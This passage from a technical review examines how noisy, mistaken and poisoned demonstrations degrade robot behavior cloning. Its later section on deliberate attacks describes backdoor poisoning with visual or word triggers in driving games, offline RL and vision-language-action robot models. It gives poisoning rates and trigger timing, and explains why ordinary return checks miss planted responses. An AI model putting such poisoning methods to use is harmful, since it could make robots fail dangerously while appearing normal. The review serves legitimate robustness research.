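The 0.4 percent figure may understate the harm, because a policy that scores only 16 when trained on clean data can't fall much further. But the loss was also small on the medium-expert files, where clean scores were higher. Plain cloning averaged 70.1 there with clean data and 67.0 with noisy actions, a loss of about 4 percent. Walker2D's clean score of 97.9 left plenty of room for a drop, and its score with noisy actions was still 89.5. Poor data may have hidden some of the harm in the main test, but it can't be the main reason the harm was so small.

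Data quality can also matter through how much the clean actions vary. The medium-replay files come from a controller whose behavior kept changing, so even the clean file contains different actions for similar states. Cloning already averages over that variation, and moderate noise adds little to it. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the clean data has no such variation, and every wrong record introduces some. This explanation fits the pattern across the studies, though none of them measured how much the clean actions varied for a given state.

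A comparison is useless when the baseline score is too low for corruption to reduce it. Yang and colleagues also tested a simulated four-legged robot in mazes, where it gets a reward only at the goal. Cloning scored 0.0 in every test, including those that corrupted only the rewards, which cloning doesn't use. It had therefore failed on clean data, so its unchanged score with 20 percent of the actions corrupted doesn't show that it is robust.

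### Differences between tasks

Even when one research group uses the same procedure, results can differ greatly between tasks. Besides the object-lifting task described earlier, Chen and colleagues tested pushing an object, turning a block in a robotic hand, and walking, again using Gaussian noise with an average of zero. The files were small, with 10,000 pairs for each of the first three tasks below and 20,000 for the walker. As before, the repaired data stands in for clean data.

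| Task | Chance of noise in each state or action | Noisy data | Repaired data | Relative shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 0.2 | 44.4% success | 90.5% success | 51% |
| Push an object | 0.2 | 68.0% success | 79.6% success | 15% |
| Turn a block in the hand | 0.4 | 45.6% success | 51.7% success | 12% |
| Walk | 0.2 | Return of 4,457 | Return of 5,066 | 12% |

The repair may have worked better on some tasks than on others, so the last column is only a rough guide to the harm. On the walker, scores varied across seeds by about 1,000 points, more than the difference itself. The lifting task still stands out. Chen and colleagues note that the moment of grasping takes up few records but decides whether the attempt succeeds. A policy that is slightly wrong there fails completely, whereas a slightly wrong push may still move the object to its target. Walking and running tasks would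 differ in a similar way, depending on the robot's stability margin.

Whether noisy states or noisy actions do more harm also depends on the task. In Pandian and Baheri's tests, noisy actions did more damage, though the state noise was much smaller. Xu and colleagues also found noisy actions more harmful on two of their hand tasks, opening a door and using a hammer. But on their three kitchen tasks, noisy states cut cloning's average score from 36.3 to 16.8, while noisy actions cut it to 22.8.

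### What the fraction counts

The same corruption rate can affect a larger share of long demonstrations than of short ones. Sriraman and colleagues tested this outside robotics, with a model that learns modular addition (addition that keeps only the remainder after division by 7) from worked solutions of 3 to 31 steps. They varied the corruption rate from 0 to 0.2, and once an error occurred, the rest of the solution became random. If the rate is the chance of an error at each step, a rate of 0.05 leaves 86 percent of three-step solutions intact but only 20 percent of 31-step ones.

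Cloning got worse once most of the solutions contained errors. In some intermediate settings, though, a little noise helped the model learn faster or better than it did from clean data. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the errors exposed the model to unusual states it could learn from. That can't explain the small gain in Yang and colleagues' action tests, where the noise changed the recorded actions but not the states.

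Whether an experiment corrupts single pairs or whole trajectories may also affect how far a memorized error spreads. The correct records around a single bad pair limit the spread, but in a corrupted trajectory the neighboring records are wrong too. At the same ε, trajectory-level corruption could therefore be worse for a network that memorizes, while the two kinds should be nearly equivalent for a policy that averages over many trajectories.

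A small experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would make two corrupted versions of one expert file with the same squared error, one by replacement and one by additive noise without clipping. A small and a large network would each train on 10,000 and 80,000 pairs from each version. If the shifted average causes the failure, extra data should restore the performance of the policies trained on additive noise and do little for the others. If memorization causes it, the small network should do better than the large one on both versions. Liu and colleagues needed less than three minutes per robot to clone from clean data, so computing time is no obstacle.

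## What changes when the demonstrator really makes the mistakes?

In most of the experiments so far, the robot acted correctly but the dataset recorded something else. But human teachers also press the wrong joystick button, overshoot the target or miss it, and the robot carries out those mistakes. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) describes such an action as the ideal action plus an error whose distribution can depend on the state. It distinguishes the ideal policy the teacher has in mind from the imperfect policy the teacher carries out.

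When the demonstrator really makes the mistakes, both the actions and the states in the file come from the imperfect policy. Ideally, both would come from the ideal policy, so that cloning would learn the right actions in the states that policy visits.

### Few long stretches of correct behavior

If the hopper's demonstrator has an independent 5 percent chance of making an error at each step, its chance of getting through 50 steps without an error is 0.95^50, or about 7.7 percent. Over 200 steps, the chance falls to about 0.0035 percent, or about one run in 28,500.

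With recording errors at the same ε, the robot behaves correctly throughout the demonstrations. If someone could find and delete the bad 5 percent of records, the expert's own runs would remain, with a few gaps. When the demonstrator really makes the errors, deleting them also leaves only correct actions, but many of those actions were taken in states that the expert would never have reached.

Real mistakes probably cluster, since a distracted operator can spoil several steps in a row. If the same 5 percent of steps came in bursts of ten, with an average of about 190 correct steps between them, roughly a third of 200-step runs would be free of errors. So the corruption fraction alone doesn't determine how much uninterrupted good behavior a file contains.

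### A model of a noisy expert

Sriraman and colleagues model a demonstrator who follows the clean expert π* with probability 1 - ε at each step, and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν:

π_ε = (1 - ε)π* + εν

Here ε is a share of steps, and ν can vary with the state and the step. The formula resembles Huber's mixture, but the demonstrator carries out the wrong actions too, so each error can change the rest of the run.

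Cloning with the log-likelihood objective approaches π_ε, since that is the policy that produced the data. The goal, however, is to match the return of π*. (A policy trained on squared error outputs the noisy expert's average action, so it can be steadier than its teacher while still being biased.)

To find out how hard this problem is even when the learner has a lot of help, Sriraman and colleagues assume that it knows ε and ν exactly and has a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes π*. The learner adds the known noise to each candidate and picks the one whose noisy version makes the recorded actions most likely.

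They measure the error by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole runs under two policies. If P and Q are the probabilities of a run under each, the distance is

Δ = ½ Σ (√P - √Q)²

summed over all possible runs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For a deterministic expert, the lost return is at most 4RΔ, where R is the largest possible total reward.

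The main bound also needs a condition called κ-domination. For any action that π* or the competing candidate might take, the probability under ν must be at most κ times the sum of the two policies' probabilities. Deterministic policies always satisfy this with κ = 1. Given n demonstrations of H steps, the chosen policy π̂ then satisfies, with probability at least 1 - δ and up to a constant factor,

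Δ(π̂, π*) ≤ (1 + εκ) / (1 - ε)^(H+2) × log(|Π|/δ) / n

At ε = 0, this becomes the bound for clean data, which has no separate factor for run length. When ε > 0, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with H. The table shows the factor 1/(1 - ε)^(H+2).

| Steps per run | Factor at ε = 0.001 | Factor at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.05 | 14 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 32,000 |
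| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2 × 10²² |

The factor stays small while ε is below about 1/H, which means less than one expected error per run. The factor is also close to the average number of demonstrations needed to get one without errors.

The proof works backward from the last step. If two candidates differ only at step h, noisy demonstrations may reveal the difference only when all the earlier steps were correct, which has probability (1 - ε)^(h-1). At each step, the noise makes the two candidates' action distributions harder to tell apart, but κ-domination limits that loss. The noise also scales down the contribution of all later differences, by a factor no smaller than 1 - ε. Multiplying these factors over H steps gives the exponential term.

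### Why a better offline algorithm cannot fix the worst case

An upper bound might only reflect a weak proof, so Sriraman and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any H of at least 2, any κ of at least 1 and any ε below 1, there is a task with three actions, a pair of policies and a noise distribution for which, up to a constant factor,

Δ(clean policies) ≥ εκ / (1 - ε)^(H+1) × Δ(noisy policies)

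With κ = 1, the expert can even be deterministic. Two clean policies can therefore behave very differently while their noisy versions produce nearly the same data, so every offline algorithm needs exponentially many demonstrations in the worst case.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A robot must walk along a narrow ledge for 199 steps and then turn left or right to reach its charger. Any wrong step makes it fall, and nothing it does afterward matters. At ε = 0.05, only about one noisy demonstration in 27,000 reaches the turn. With 10,000 demonstrations, there is a 69 percent chance that none does, in which case the learner has to guess which way to turn. If it guesses wrong, it fails in every run, because a policy that has learned the first 199 steps always reaches the turn.

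The ledge is an extreme case because one mistake ends all useful behavior, whereas many robots can recover. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the stronger expert removes about 99 percent of a deviation within 20 steps, so an early error doesn't hide what the expert would do near the end of the run. The lower bound therefore doesn't establish that a 1,000-step hopper run at ε = 0.05 needs 10²² demonstrations. It does rule out a general guarantee that avoids exponential growth, even when the learner knows the noise exactly.

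### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The exponential growth disappears if the learner can keep consulting the noisy expert. In the algorithm by Sriraman and colleagues, called NAIL, every candidate policy starts with the same weight. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Pick a candidate at random according to the weights and run it.
2. Ask the noisy expert what it would do at every state in that run.
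3. Multiply each candidate's weight by the likelihood of those answers under its noisy version, raised to the power 1/H.

After n rounds, the algorithm picks one round at random and returns the weighted mixture of candidates from that round. Up to a constant factor, its expected error is at most

H/(1 - ε) × √(log|Π| / n)

This guarantee holds for any noise distribution and does not require κ-domination. Doubling the run length quadruples the number of rounds needed. In the offline bound at ε = 0.05, going from 200 to 400 steps multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 28,500.

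Querying helps because the robot never carries out the expert's wrong answers, so demonstrator errors again act like recording errors. On the ledge, a learner that has worked out the first 199 steps can walk to the turn and ask the expert about it any number of times, even if 5 percent of the answers are wrong.

The drawback is that the expert has to be available during training. That is easy when the expert is another program. A human expert would have to supply the right torques for states that another policy produced, which seems much harder than steering the robot directly.

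### When the expert is unidentifiable

So far the learner has known both ε and ν, which is rare in practice. Without that knowledge, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the expert's policy. Suppose that at one state, the hopper's records show a forward push 60 percent of the time and a backward push 40 percent. The expert may always intend to push forward but make mistakes 40 percent of the time, or it may deliberately mix the two pushes and never make a mistake. Both explanations would produce the same data, and asking the expert again would give the same 60-40 split.

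Sriraman and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming a deterministic expert, an error rate of at most α, and a noise distribution that gives no single action more than probability ρ. The expert's action then appears with probability at least 1 - α, while any wrong action appears with probability at most αρ. The right action is certain to be the most common one if

α(1 + ρ) < 1

If all the errors can fall on one wrong action, ρ is 1 and α must be below one half. If no wrong action can account for more than a tenth of them, α can be as high as 0.9. Under these assumptions, a variant of NAIL that always takes the most likely action needs the same number of rounds regardless of run length.

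This condition separates scattered errors from consistent ones. A learner can still identify the right action when the demonstrator makes many different mistakes, but a demonstrator who makes the same mistake more than half the time looks like an expert at a different task.

### Tests with arithmetic and word problems

Sriraman and colleagues tested their approach on language models. One test used the longest version of the modular-addition task from earlier, in which a small model writes 31 running totals, each a single digit. At each step, the noisy teacher has a 0.2 chance of writing a random digit, which is correct one time in seven. After its first wrong digit, every digit it writes is random.

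Only about 0.3 percent of the teacher's solutions are entirely correct. On average, the teacher gets just under five digits right before its first mistake, so about 84 percent of the recorded digits come at or after the first mistake, although the nominal ε is only 0.2.

Cloning failed to solve the task even after training on 3 million of these solutions, although it had learned faster than any of the querying methods on clean ones. Two practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy with the noisy teacher. Standard on-policy distillation failed, though it also gives a student model the teacher's feedback on the student's own output.

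The difference lies in how the student chooses its digits while it collects feedback. In standard distillation, it samples them from its own probabilities, so it soon makes a mistake, after which this teacher's answers are useless. In the practical NAIL, it takes the most likely digit at each step, so it more often stays in states where the teacher still gives good answers.

The other test used GSM-8K, a set of math word problems. The teacher was a small Gemma language model that solved about 60 percent of the problems at its normal setting. For the noisy version, the researchers raised its temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, until it often wrote gibberish and solved none. The student, an even smaller Gemma model, solved 9 percent before training. Cloning the noisy teacher reduced its score to zero. Training with NAIL raised it above 9 percent, though only one version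 of NAIL did so according to the main text, and both did according to the appendix.

These results support querying in the right states more than they test the theorem. The practical versions use gradient descent and train directly on the noisy answers, without correcting for known noise. A higher temperature also changes all the word probabilities, whereas the theorem assumes occasional errors from a separate distribution.

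Both tests use discrete symbols as actions, not continuous controls, and the researchers designed the arithmetic teacher so that it cannot recover from a mistake. On a robot, the dynamics or the person steering may undo the effect of a wrong torque. The tests resemble the ledge much more than a hopper with a wide stability margin.

### Can mistakes teach recovery?

If the demonstrator corrects a mistake, the file gains examples that a flawless run would not contain. The one-dimensional system from earlier, s' = 1.1s + u with the expert u = -0.3s, shows how useful these examples can be. Suppose the demonstrator adds 0.1 or -0.1, with equal chance, to a random 5 percent of actions. Each run starts at s = 0.1 and lasts 1,000 steps.

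If the demonstrator really makes the errors, they keep pushing the state away from zero, and the expert keeps bringing it back. A straight-line fit to a single run estimates the response of -0.3 with a standard error of about 0.019. If the same errors exist only in the recording, the state settles near zero, so most records contain little information about the response. The standard error is then about 0.13, and it would take about 50 runs to match the precision of one run with real errors.

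This benefit depends on the errors being independent from step to step. An operator who pushes too far forward for half a second moves the robot forward while still pushing. The file then pairs a forward state with a forward push, and the fit treats the mistake as part of the expert's response. If the errors have a correlation of φ from one step to the next, and c is the expert's true loop factor (the share of a deviation that remains after one step), a straight-line fit converges to the loop factor

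(c + φ) / (1 + cφ)

For c = 0.8, this gives 0.8 when φ = 0, 0.93 when φ = 0.5 and 0.99 when φ = 0.9. The learned response weakens from -0.30 to -0.17 and then to -0.11, so the policy recovers much more slowly than its teacher. More data doesn't help. If nothing else disturbs the system, the size of the errors doesn't matter either, but independent disturbances would reduce the bias. Sriraman and colleagues cite Swamy and colleagues (2022) on this problem of correlated errors.

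There is little experimental evidence that real mistakes help. DART, a 2017 method, disturbs the expert during data collection so that the demonstrations include recoveries. But in Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, disturbed runs helped only when the dataset recorded the expert's intended actions. Recording the actions the robot carried out instead amounts to demonstrator error at every step, and the recoveries in those runs didn't make up for those errors.

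Mild noise sometimes helped cloning in the arithmetic task, but that isn't good evidence either, because the teacher's digits after a mistake are random and the file contains no recoveries to copy. The noise may have helped in another way, such as by keeping the model from becoming overconfident.

A more convincing test would have the demonstrator make mistakes while controlling a robot, at, say, 1, 5 and 20 percent of steps. For each rate, one policy would learn from those runs and another from clean runs with the same errors added to the recorded data. If recoveries matter, the policy trained on the real mistakes should do better at low error rates, at least on robots with a wide stability margin.

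### Whole demonstrations of poor quality

Some demonstrators are worse than others from start to finish. robomimic, a 2021 collection of robot-manipulation data, includes recordings from operators of differing skill, and researchers still use it to study the effect of those differences. In the later comparison from *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, the worse operators were mostly slow rather than wrong. A slow demonstration still reaches the goal, so slowness is a mild flaw.

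In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher kind on simulated robots. They trained a controller by reinforcement learning and saved an early, poor version and the final, good one. They built six artificial demonstrators, each contributing 5,000 state-action pairs drawn from the two versions in different proportions. Overall, half of the pairs came from the good controller in one test and a tenth in the other. The table gives mean returns. Those for cloning are averaged over the last five saved policies, and ± shows the spread.

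| Robot | Good controller | Poor controller | Cloning, 50% good pairs | Cloning, 10% good pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,266 | 1,342 ± 165 | 1,473 ± 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 4,030 | 2,318 ± 521 | 3,754 ± 221 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 42 | 21 ± 23 | 28 ± 12 |
| Walker2D | 5,639 | 554 | 308 ± 112 | 437 ± 69 |

When half the pairs came from the good controller, cloning did worse than the poor controller on every robot except Ant. It also scored lower on all four robots than when only a tenth of the pairs came from the good controller, though only HalfCheetah's difference is clearly larger than the spread.

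A shifted average could explain this. A gait halfway between two working gaits may not work. When nine tenths of the pairs come from the poor controller, the average stays close to that controller's gait, which is slow but consistent.

Pan and colleagues don't report results for cloning from the good pairs alone, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from mixing in bad pairs. Training was also unstable. With half the pairs good, the best Swimmer policy saved at any point scored 329, almost as much as the good controller, while the last five saved averaged 21. Picking the best of many policies by their true return exaggerates what cloning can do, but a gap that large means the final scores don't reflect the data alone.

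These files contain no mistakes followed by good corrections, because each pair comes from a run with a single controller. The good controller never has to recover from a state that the poor one produced, so a cloned policy that ends up in such a state has only the poor controller's actions to imitate.

### Scattered noise and a consistent wrong goal

A skilled demonstrator can also teach the wrong thing. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 130 demonstrations of a real robot arm moving a cup. In 100 of them, the arm put the cup down properly. In the other 30, it carried the cup to a displaced point, where the cup toppled when released. These 30 movements are smooth, plausible and consistent with one another.

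The policy trained on all 130 demonstrations also learned the wrong release. A policy trained without the 30 bad demonstrations succeeded in all 20 trials on the robot, so the harm came from the bad data rather than a shortage of good data, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

This policy minimized absolute error, which favors the median action, whereas squared error favors the mean. If 23 percent of the records at every state were wrong, the median should have stayed with the correct majority. It probably didn't because the wrong demonstrations lead to states that the correct ones rarely reach. Once the arm has moved toward the displaced point, nearly all the records nearby come from the 30 bad runs, so the median action there is to continue toward that point.

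Scattered errors rarely take over a region in this way, because correct records surround each wrong one. The two kinds of error also differ in how easily further training removes them. A short round of extra training on only the 100 good demonstrations moved the policy's actions, where the right and wrong movements diverge, 1.6 percent of the way toward those of policies trained without the bad demonstrations. Li and colleagues left zero-mean noise out of their study because they consider such extra training the better remedy for it.

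A small change can still greatly affect success. When Li and colleagues edited the policy's actions around the moment of release, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, although the edit closed only about a quarter of the gap in the actions the arm carried out. The release decides the outcome, much as the grasp did in Chen and colleagues' lifting task.

They also created a consistent wrong goal in a simulated task where a policy learns to push a T-shaped block to a target. They reflected 80 of the 286 demonstrations left to right, so those runs show the block being pushed just as skillfully toward a mirrored target, and no single record in them looks wrong.

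Methods that look for inconsistency therefore have little to detect. Sagheb and Losey describe one that treats consistent actions as a sign of a good demonstrator, and their own method assumes that all the teachers intend the same task. If thirty people agreed on the wrong release point, they would pass the first method's consistency check and violate the second method's assumption. Pan and colleagues can sort their pairs into two groups without labels, often almost perfectly, but they still have to ask an expert about at least one pair to learn which group is good.

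## How much more harm can a deliberate attacker do?

In the cup-moving task, thirty consistent bad demonstrations taught the arm the wrong release point. Someone who can edit a data set could create that kind of consistency on purpose. The attacker might want a policy that always performs badly, or one that performs normally until a chosen signal appears, such as a mark in the camera image, and then does something else. Security researchers call this hidden response a backdoor. It requires a different kind of damage, because the attacker wants the return to stay high when the signal is absent.

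### Lowering the ordinary return

Random corruption does much less harm than it could, because wrong values with random signs partly cancel and many of them fall in states where a slightly wrong action matters little. An attacker, such as the adversary in Liu and colleagues' definition, can choose errors that don't cancel and place them in states where they do more harm.

*CUPID* (2025), a method for selecting robot demonstrations, defines how much a demonstration matters as the derivative of the policy's expected return with respect to that demonstration's weight in training. If this derivative varies a lot between demonstrations, so does the harm from corrupting one. An attacker who has only the demonstrations can't calculate it directly, because it depends on the robot's dynamics and the reward, which the demonstrations don't contain.

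Yang and colleagues provide the best measurements of how the direction of changes to the actions affects cloning in continuous control. Their directed changes to 30 percent of the actions halved cloning's average score. The table gives the score for each robot and includes their test with random noise of twice the usual size.

| Robot | Clean | Random noise | Random noise, doubled | Directed changes |
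|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.8 ± 0.9 | 36.2 ± 0.3 | Not tested | 14.0 ± 1.1 |
| Walker2D | 16.0 ± 7.4 | 18.1 ± 2.1 | 13.3 | 5.4 ± 0.4 |
| Hopper | 19.5 ± 3.4 | 22.8 ± 7.0 | 16.0 | 15.5 ± 2.2 |

On HalfCheetah, directed changes lowered the score by about 60 percent, while random ones did not lower it. Some of that difference may come from the size of the changes. A search for the worst change tends to push each value to the limit, which was one standard deviation of the action, so the directed changes could have up to three times the average squared error of the random ones.

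The doubled noise helps separate the effect of a change's size from the effect of its direction, because the noise's average squared error is larger than the directed changes could reach. On Walker2D, the directed changes still did much more harm, so direction probably matters there. On the hopper, the doubled noise and the directed changes led to almost the same score.

Directed changes to the recorded states did no more damage than random ones. Cloning scored 34.5, 12.7 and 21.6 on the three robots with directed changes, and 33.4, 9.6 and 21.5 with random noise. The directed changes came from a search for altered states with low scores under a value function. This search may have mostly found states that are bad whatever the robot does, such as the start of a fall. A policy that rarely visits those states would lose little by learning the wrong action there.

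This was also far from the worst possible attack, because Yang and colleagues still picked the records at random, and their search used another algorithm's value estimates instead of the cloned policy's return.

### Choosing which records to alter

The choice of which records to alter can matter a great deal, as an experiment with a simulated moon landing shows. In *Divide and Repair*, Dasgupta (2023) started from 1,000 good demonstrations of LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft fires one of three engines or none. He replaced some actions with ones that would take the craft far from where it should go, then trained policies to imitate the altered demonstrations. He varied the share of demonstrations altered, the share of actions altered within each of them, and the position of the altered stretch. The third column below multiplies the two shares to give the overall share of actions altered,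 assuming demonstrations of similar length.

| Runs altered | Actions altered in each | Share of all actions | Reward, altered at the start | Reward, altered at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 27% | 275 | 269 |
| 60% | 30% | 18% | -228 | 144 |
| 90% | 30% | 27% | -478 | 128 |

Training on clean runs gave a score of about 269. The first and last rows have the same overall share of wrong actions, but the score doesn't drop in the first row and falls drastically in the last.

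This is probably because the right action needs a majority in each situation. When 30 percent of the runs are bad, at least about 70 percent of the records at any stage of the landing are still right, so a policy that picks the most common action still picks the right one. But when 90 percent of the runs are bad only at the start, 90 percent of the early records are wrong, even though most of the file is correct.

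Wrong actions at the start of a run did more harm than wrong actions at the end in all six settings with 60 or 90 percent of the runs altered. Dasgupta attributes this to compounding error.

A more elaborate attack, which used the reward to pick scattered steps to alter, mostly did less harm than altering the start of the run. The individual figures are noisy, however. For one setting of this attack, the paper gives rewards of both 218 and -45 before any repair, apparently for the same conditions.

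### An earlier test with reversed actions

Hussein, Petrik and colleagues studied adversarial demonstrations for behavior cloning slightly earlier than Liu and colleagues, in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021). They used two small control problems with discrete actions: Mountain-Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing itself upward. They made bad demonstrations by swapping the expert's actions, so that a push one way was recorded as a push the other way.

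Plain cloning got worse as more of these demonstrations were added. Once the bad demonstrations outnumbered the good ones, every method tested behaved almost randomly. The results are reported as curves, so it is hard to say how much harm a given fraction of bad demonstrations did.

In the earlier test, the reversed actions were recording errors. *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, the group's conference paper by Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, simulated those actions, which made them demonstrator errors. It used only six demonstrations, so a single bad one made up 17 percent of the trajectories.

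In these papers, "adversarial" covers any demonstration that gets the structure of the task wrong, such as a tired person making tea without adding the tea bag, even if there is no malice.

As with the mirrored block-pushing runs, consistent errors are harder to spot than random ones. In a small grid world, Hussein and colleagues' method gave zero weight to three random demonstrations even though there were only two correct ones.

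### Planting a hidden response

An attacker who wants a backdoor needs much less data and doesn't have to record any wrong actions. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, using a car-racing game. The policy sees an image of the track and chooses one of five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. They added a small visual mark to some of the images in which the expert accelerated and left every recorded action unchanged. The policy could then learn to associate the mark with accelerating.

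They altered 5 percent of the acceleration records, or 2.31 percent of the whole file. The table gives averages over ten training seeds, with standard errors for the return.

| Training data | Ordinary return | Chooses to accelerate when it sees the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 841.3 ± 1.7 | 30.8% |
| 2.31% altered, conspicuous mark | 839.0 ± 1.3 | 96.5% |
| 2.31% altered, subtle mark | 836.6 ± 1.8 | 80.4% |

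The difference in return between the first two rows is about the size of its standard error, so the ordinary return does not reveal the alteration. The clean policy accelerates in 31 percent of marked images because accelerating is often the right choice anyway.

Such a small number of records is probably enough because marked images act as a separate kind of state. Every record with a marked image shows the same action, so the correct records elsewhere do little to weaken the association between the mark and that action.

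The same reasoning explains the normal return. If 5 percent of the acceleration records are 2.31 percent of the file, acceleration makes up about 46 percent of all records. Marking the images in 5 percent of those records lowers acceleration's share of the unmarked images only from 46 to 45 percent, so the policy drives almost exactly as before when there is no mark.

Kalra and colleagues found that the return stayed roughly stable until they had altered more than 70 to 80 percent of the acceleration records, then fell sharply and collapsed at 100 percent. They suggest that training became unstable. A simpler explanation is that too few ordinary examples of acceleration remained. At 80 percent, only about 15 percent of the unmarked images show the expert accelerating. At 100 percent none do, so the policy has no examples from which to learn to accelerate on an ordinary road.

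### When the signal appears

The harm from a planted response depends heavily on timing. Kalra and colleagues showed the mark to the trained policy for up to 100 steps per run. When they chose the steps at random, the average return was 795, compared with 833 without the mark, a difference that chance could nearly explain. When they chose critical steps, where only one action was likely to be right and that action wasn't accelerating, the average fell to -4,732. With the subtle mark, the average return was 842 at random steps and 577 at critical steps, compared with 858 when the mark wasn't shown.

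Accelerating on a straight road does no harm, but accelerating into a sharp bend can take the car off the track, where its errors compound.

The -4,732 figure deserves some caution. Under Gym's usual scoring, the car loses a tenth of a point per frame and 100 points for leaving the playing area, so a standard run of 1,000 frames can't score much below -200. Some failed runs presumably went on much longer. The failures were also very uneven, with a standard error of 1,179. The one-third drop with the subtle mark gives a better idea of the harm.

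### What a normal return can't rule out

The return measures only how the policy behaves in the states that the test runs visit. A policy with a planted response can drive well in all of them, so a normal return doesn't show that the training data were clean. More test runs wouldn't reveal the response unless the mark happened to appear in one of them.

Other checks fail for the same reason. The recorded actions in Kalra and colleagues' altered files are all correct, so comparing them with the expert's would reveal nothing wrong. Training two networks on separate halves of the file and comparing their actions can reveal memorized records, but would probably miss the backdoor, because both halves would contain marked images and the networks would agree about them.

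This also limits what the earlier experiments can show. If a policy keeps its score when 30 percent of the demonstrated actions are slightly noisy, that is good evidence that it tolerates this kind of noise, but no evidence of how it would perform if an attacker chose the changes.

### Evidence from robots

Kalra and colleagues tested only one game, with image input and five discrete actions, so their results aren't direct evidence about the hopper or any other continuous-control task. But averaging should offer little protection in continuous control either, because if every marked record contains nearly the same torque, the average will be close to that torque.

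The closest evidence on simulated robot control comes from offline reinforcement learning. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) altered 10 percent of the data for three robot-control tasks and one driving task, then trained nine algorithms on each. Without the attacker's trigger signal, performance fell by only 3.4 percent on average. When the signal appeared for 20 steps, about 5 percent of a run, performance fell by 54 to 65 percent on the robot tasks and 47 percent on the driving task.

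A signal that lasted several consecutive steps did more damage than one that appeared for the same number of separate steps. This fits the earlier account of stability, since a robot can partly recover between isolated wrong actions. Further training on clean data barely helped, changing performance with the signal present by between -0.9 and 8.1 percent.

These numbers don't show how much performance plain behavior cloning would lose, because Gong and colleagues also altered rewards and averaged their results over nine algorithms.

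Since 2025, most of this research has moved to vision-language-action models, large networks that learn, largely from demonstrations, to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark that compares attacks on these models, found that three methods planted responses with high success rates while the models performed normally on ordinary inputs.

*!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) tested an attack on smolVLA, a small open-source robot model with continuous actions. Without the trigger word in the instruction, the robot succeeded about half the time, whether or not the training data contained poisoned episodes. With the trigger word, one poisoned episode lowered the success rate, and just three reduced it to zero. After one poisoned episode, the robot still moved in roughly the right direction but not precisely enough to finish the task, so a check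 that it was moving sensibly would have missed the problem.

But altering the data doesn't always work. *BadVLA* (2025) reached failure rates as high as 98 to 100 percent when its signal was present and largely preserved the model's success rate when it was absent, but it did so by changing the training objective. When the same tests used simpler poisoning methods, including one that only altered the data, the model either failed at everything or ignored the signal. This result is much less alarming than the one from the racing game, and it suggests that an attack's success depends on the model and on how the attacker changes the records.

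The failure rates also need a baseline, because a robot can fail without an attack. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) found that models trained only on clean data failed, on average, between about 6 and 32 percent of their tasks with the signal in view. Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. Several earlier attacks disrupted the original task without getting the robot to do what the attacker wanted.

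With 1 percent of the data altered, the method in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* steered the model where the attacker wanted in about 75 to 80 percent of trials on average, without harming ordinary performance. This held for models with discrete actions and models with continuous ones. But the method also controls how the model updates during training, so an attacker who can only edit the demonstrations may achieve less.

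## What prevents the failure, and what does that reveal about its cause?

If a remedy corrects only the shifted average and the return recovers, the shifted average probably caused the failure. But few remedies are that selective. Deleting a wrong record, for example, stops it from shifting the average and also stops the network from memorizing it, so either effect could explain a recovery.

### Changing the loss

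The simplest remedy is to replace squared error with absolute error, |a - m|, while keeping the same data and network. Training then converges to the median recorded action instead of the mean.

Suppose the expert always applies the torque a* in some state, and more than half of the records for that state are correct. If the network's output is below a*, more than half of the records lie above it, so raising the output toward a* reduces the total absolute error. Likewise, if the output is above a*, lowering it toward a* reduces the error. The error is therefore smallest at a*, wherever the wrong records lie.

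Huang and Lederer describe both absolute error and the Huber loss, which is a compromise between absolute and squared error. For an error r, the Huber loss is ½r² when |r| is at most a threshold k, and k(|r| - ½k) beyond it. Every record past the threshold pulls on the output with the same strength, however large its error. The table shows the torque a policy learns under each loss from unlimited data when the right torque is 0.6 and a fifth of the records are wrong.

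| Loss | Wrong values are a random ±1 | Wrong values are uniform from -1 to 1 | Wrong values are all -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.280 |
| Huber, k = 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.575 |
| Absolute error | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The median is slightly off if the expert's own actions vary. If the correct torques follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the wrong fifth all lie below them, the median of the file is about 0.32σ too low. Huang and Lederer also object that these losses use clean data less efficiently. For normally distributed data, a median needs about 57 percent more records than a mean for the same precision. That seems a small drawback, since the median removes a bias that more data never corrects.

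Absolute error doesn't prevent memorization. A network that fits every record exactly has zero loss under both squared and absolute error, so neither loss favors ignoring the corrupted records. Absolute error may slow memorization, because its gradient with respect to the prediction is no larger for a record that is far off than for one that is slightly off.

Corrupted states remain a problem too. In the earlier example with noise in 30 percent of the recorded leans, training with absolute error produces exactly the right response for readings up to about 2.3 standard deviations, because enough of those readings are correct. At three standard deviations, most readings are noisy, and absolute error produces about 61 percent of the right torque, slightly less than the 63 percent from squared error. If every recorded state is noisy, both losses produce the same weakened response.

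Absolute error also fails where wrong records form a local majority, as they probably did for the cup-moving policy of Li and colleagues.

### Stopping early and averaging several networks

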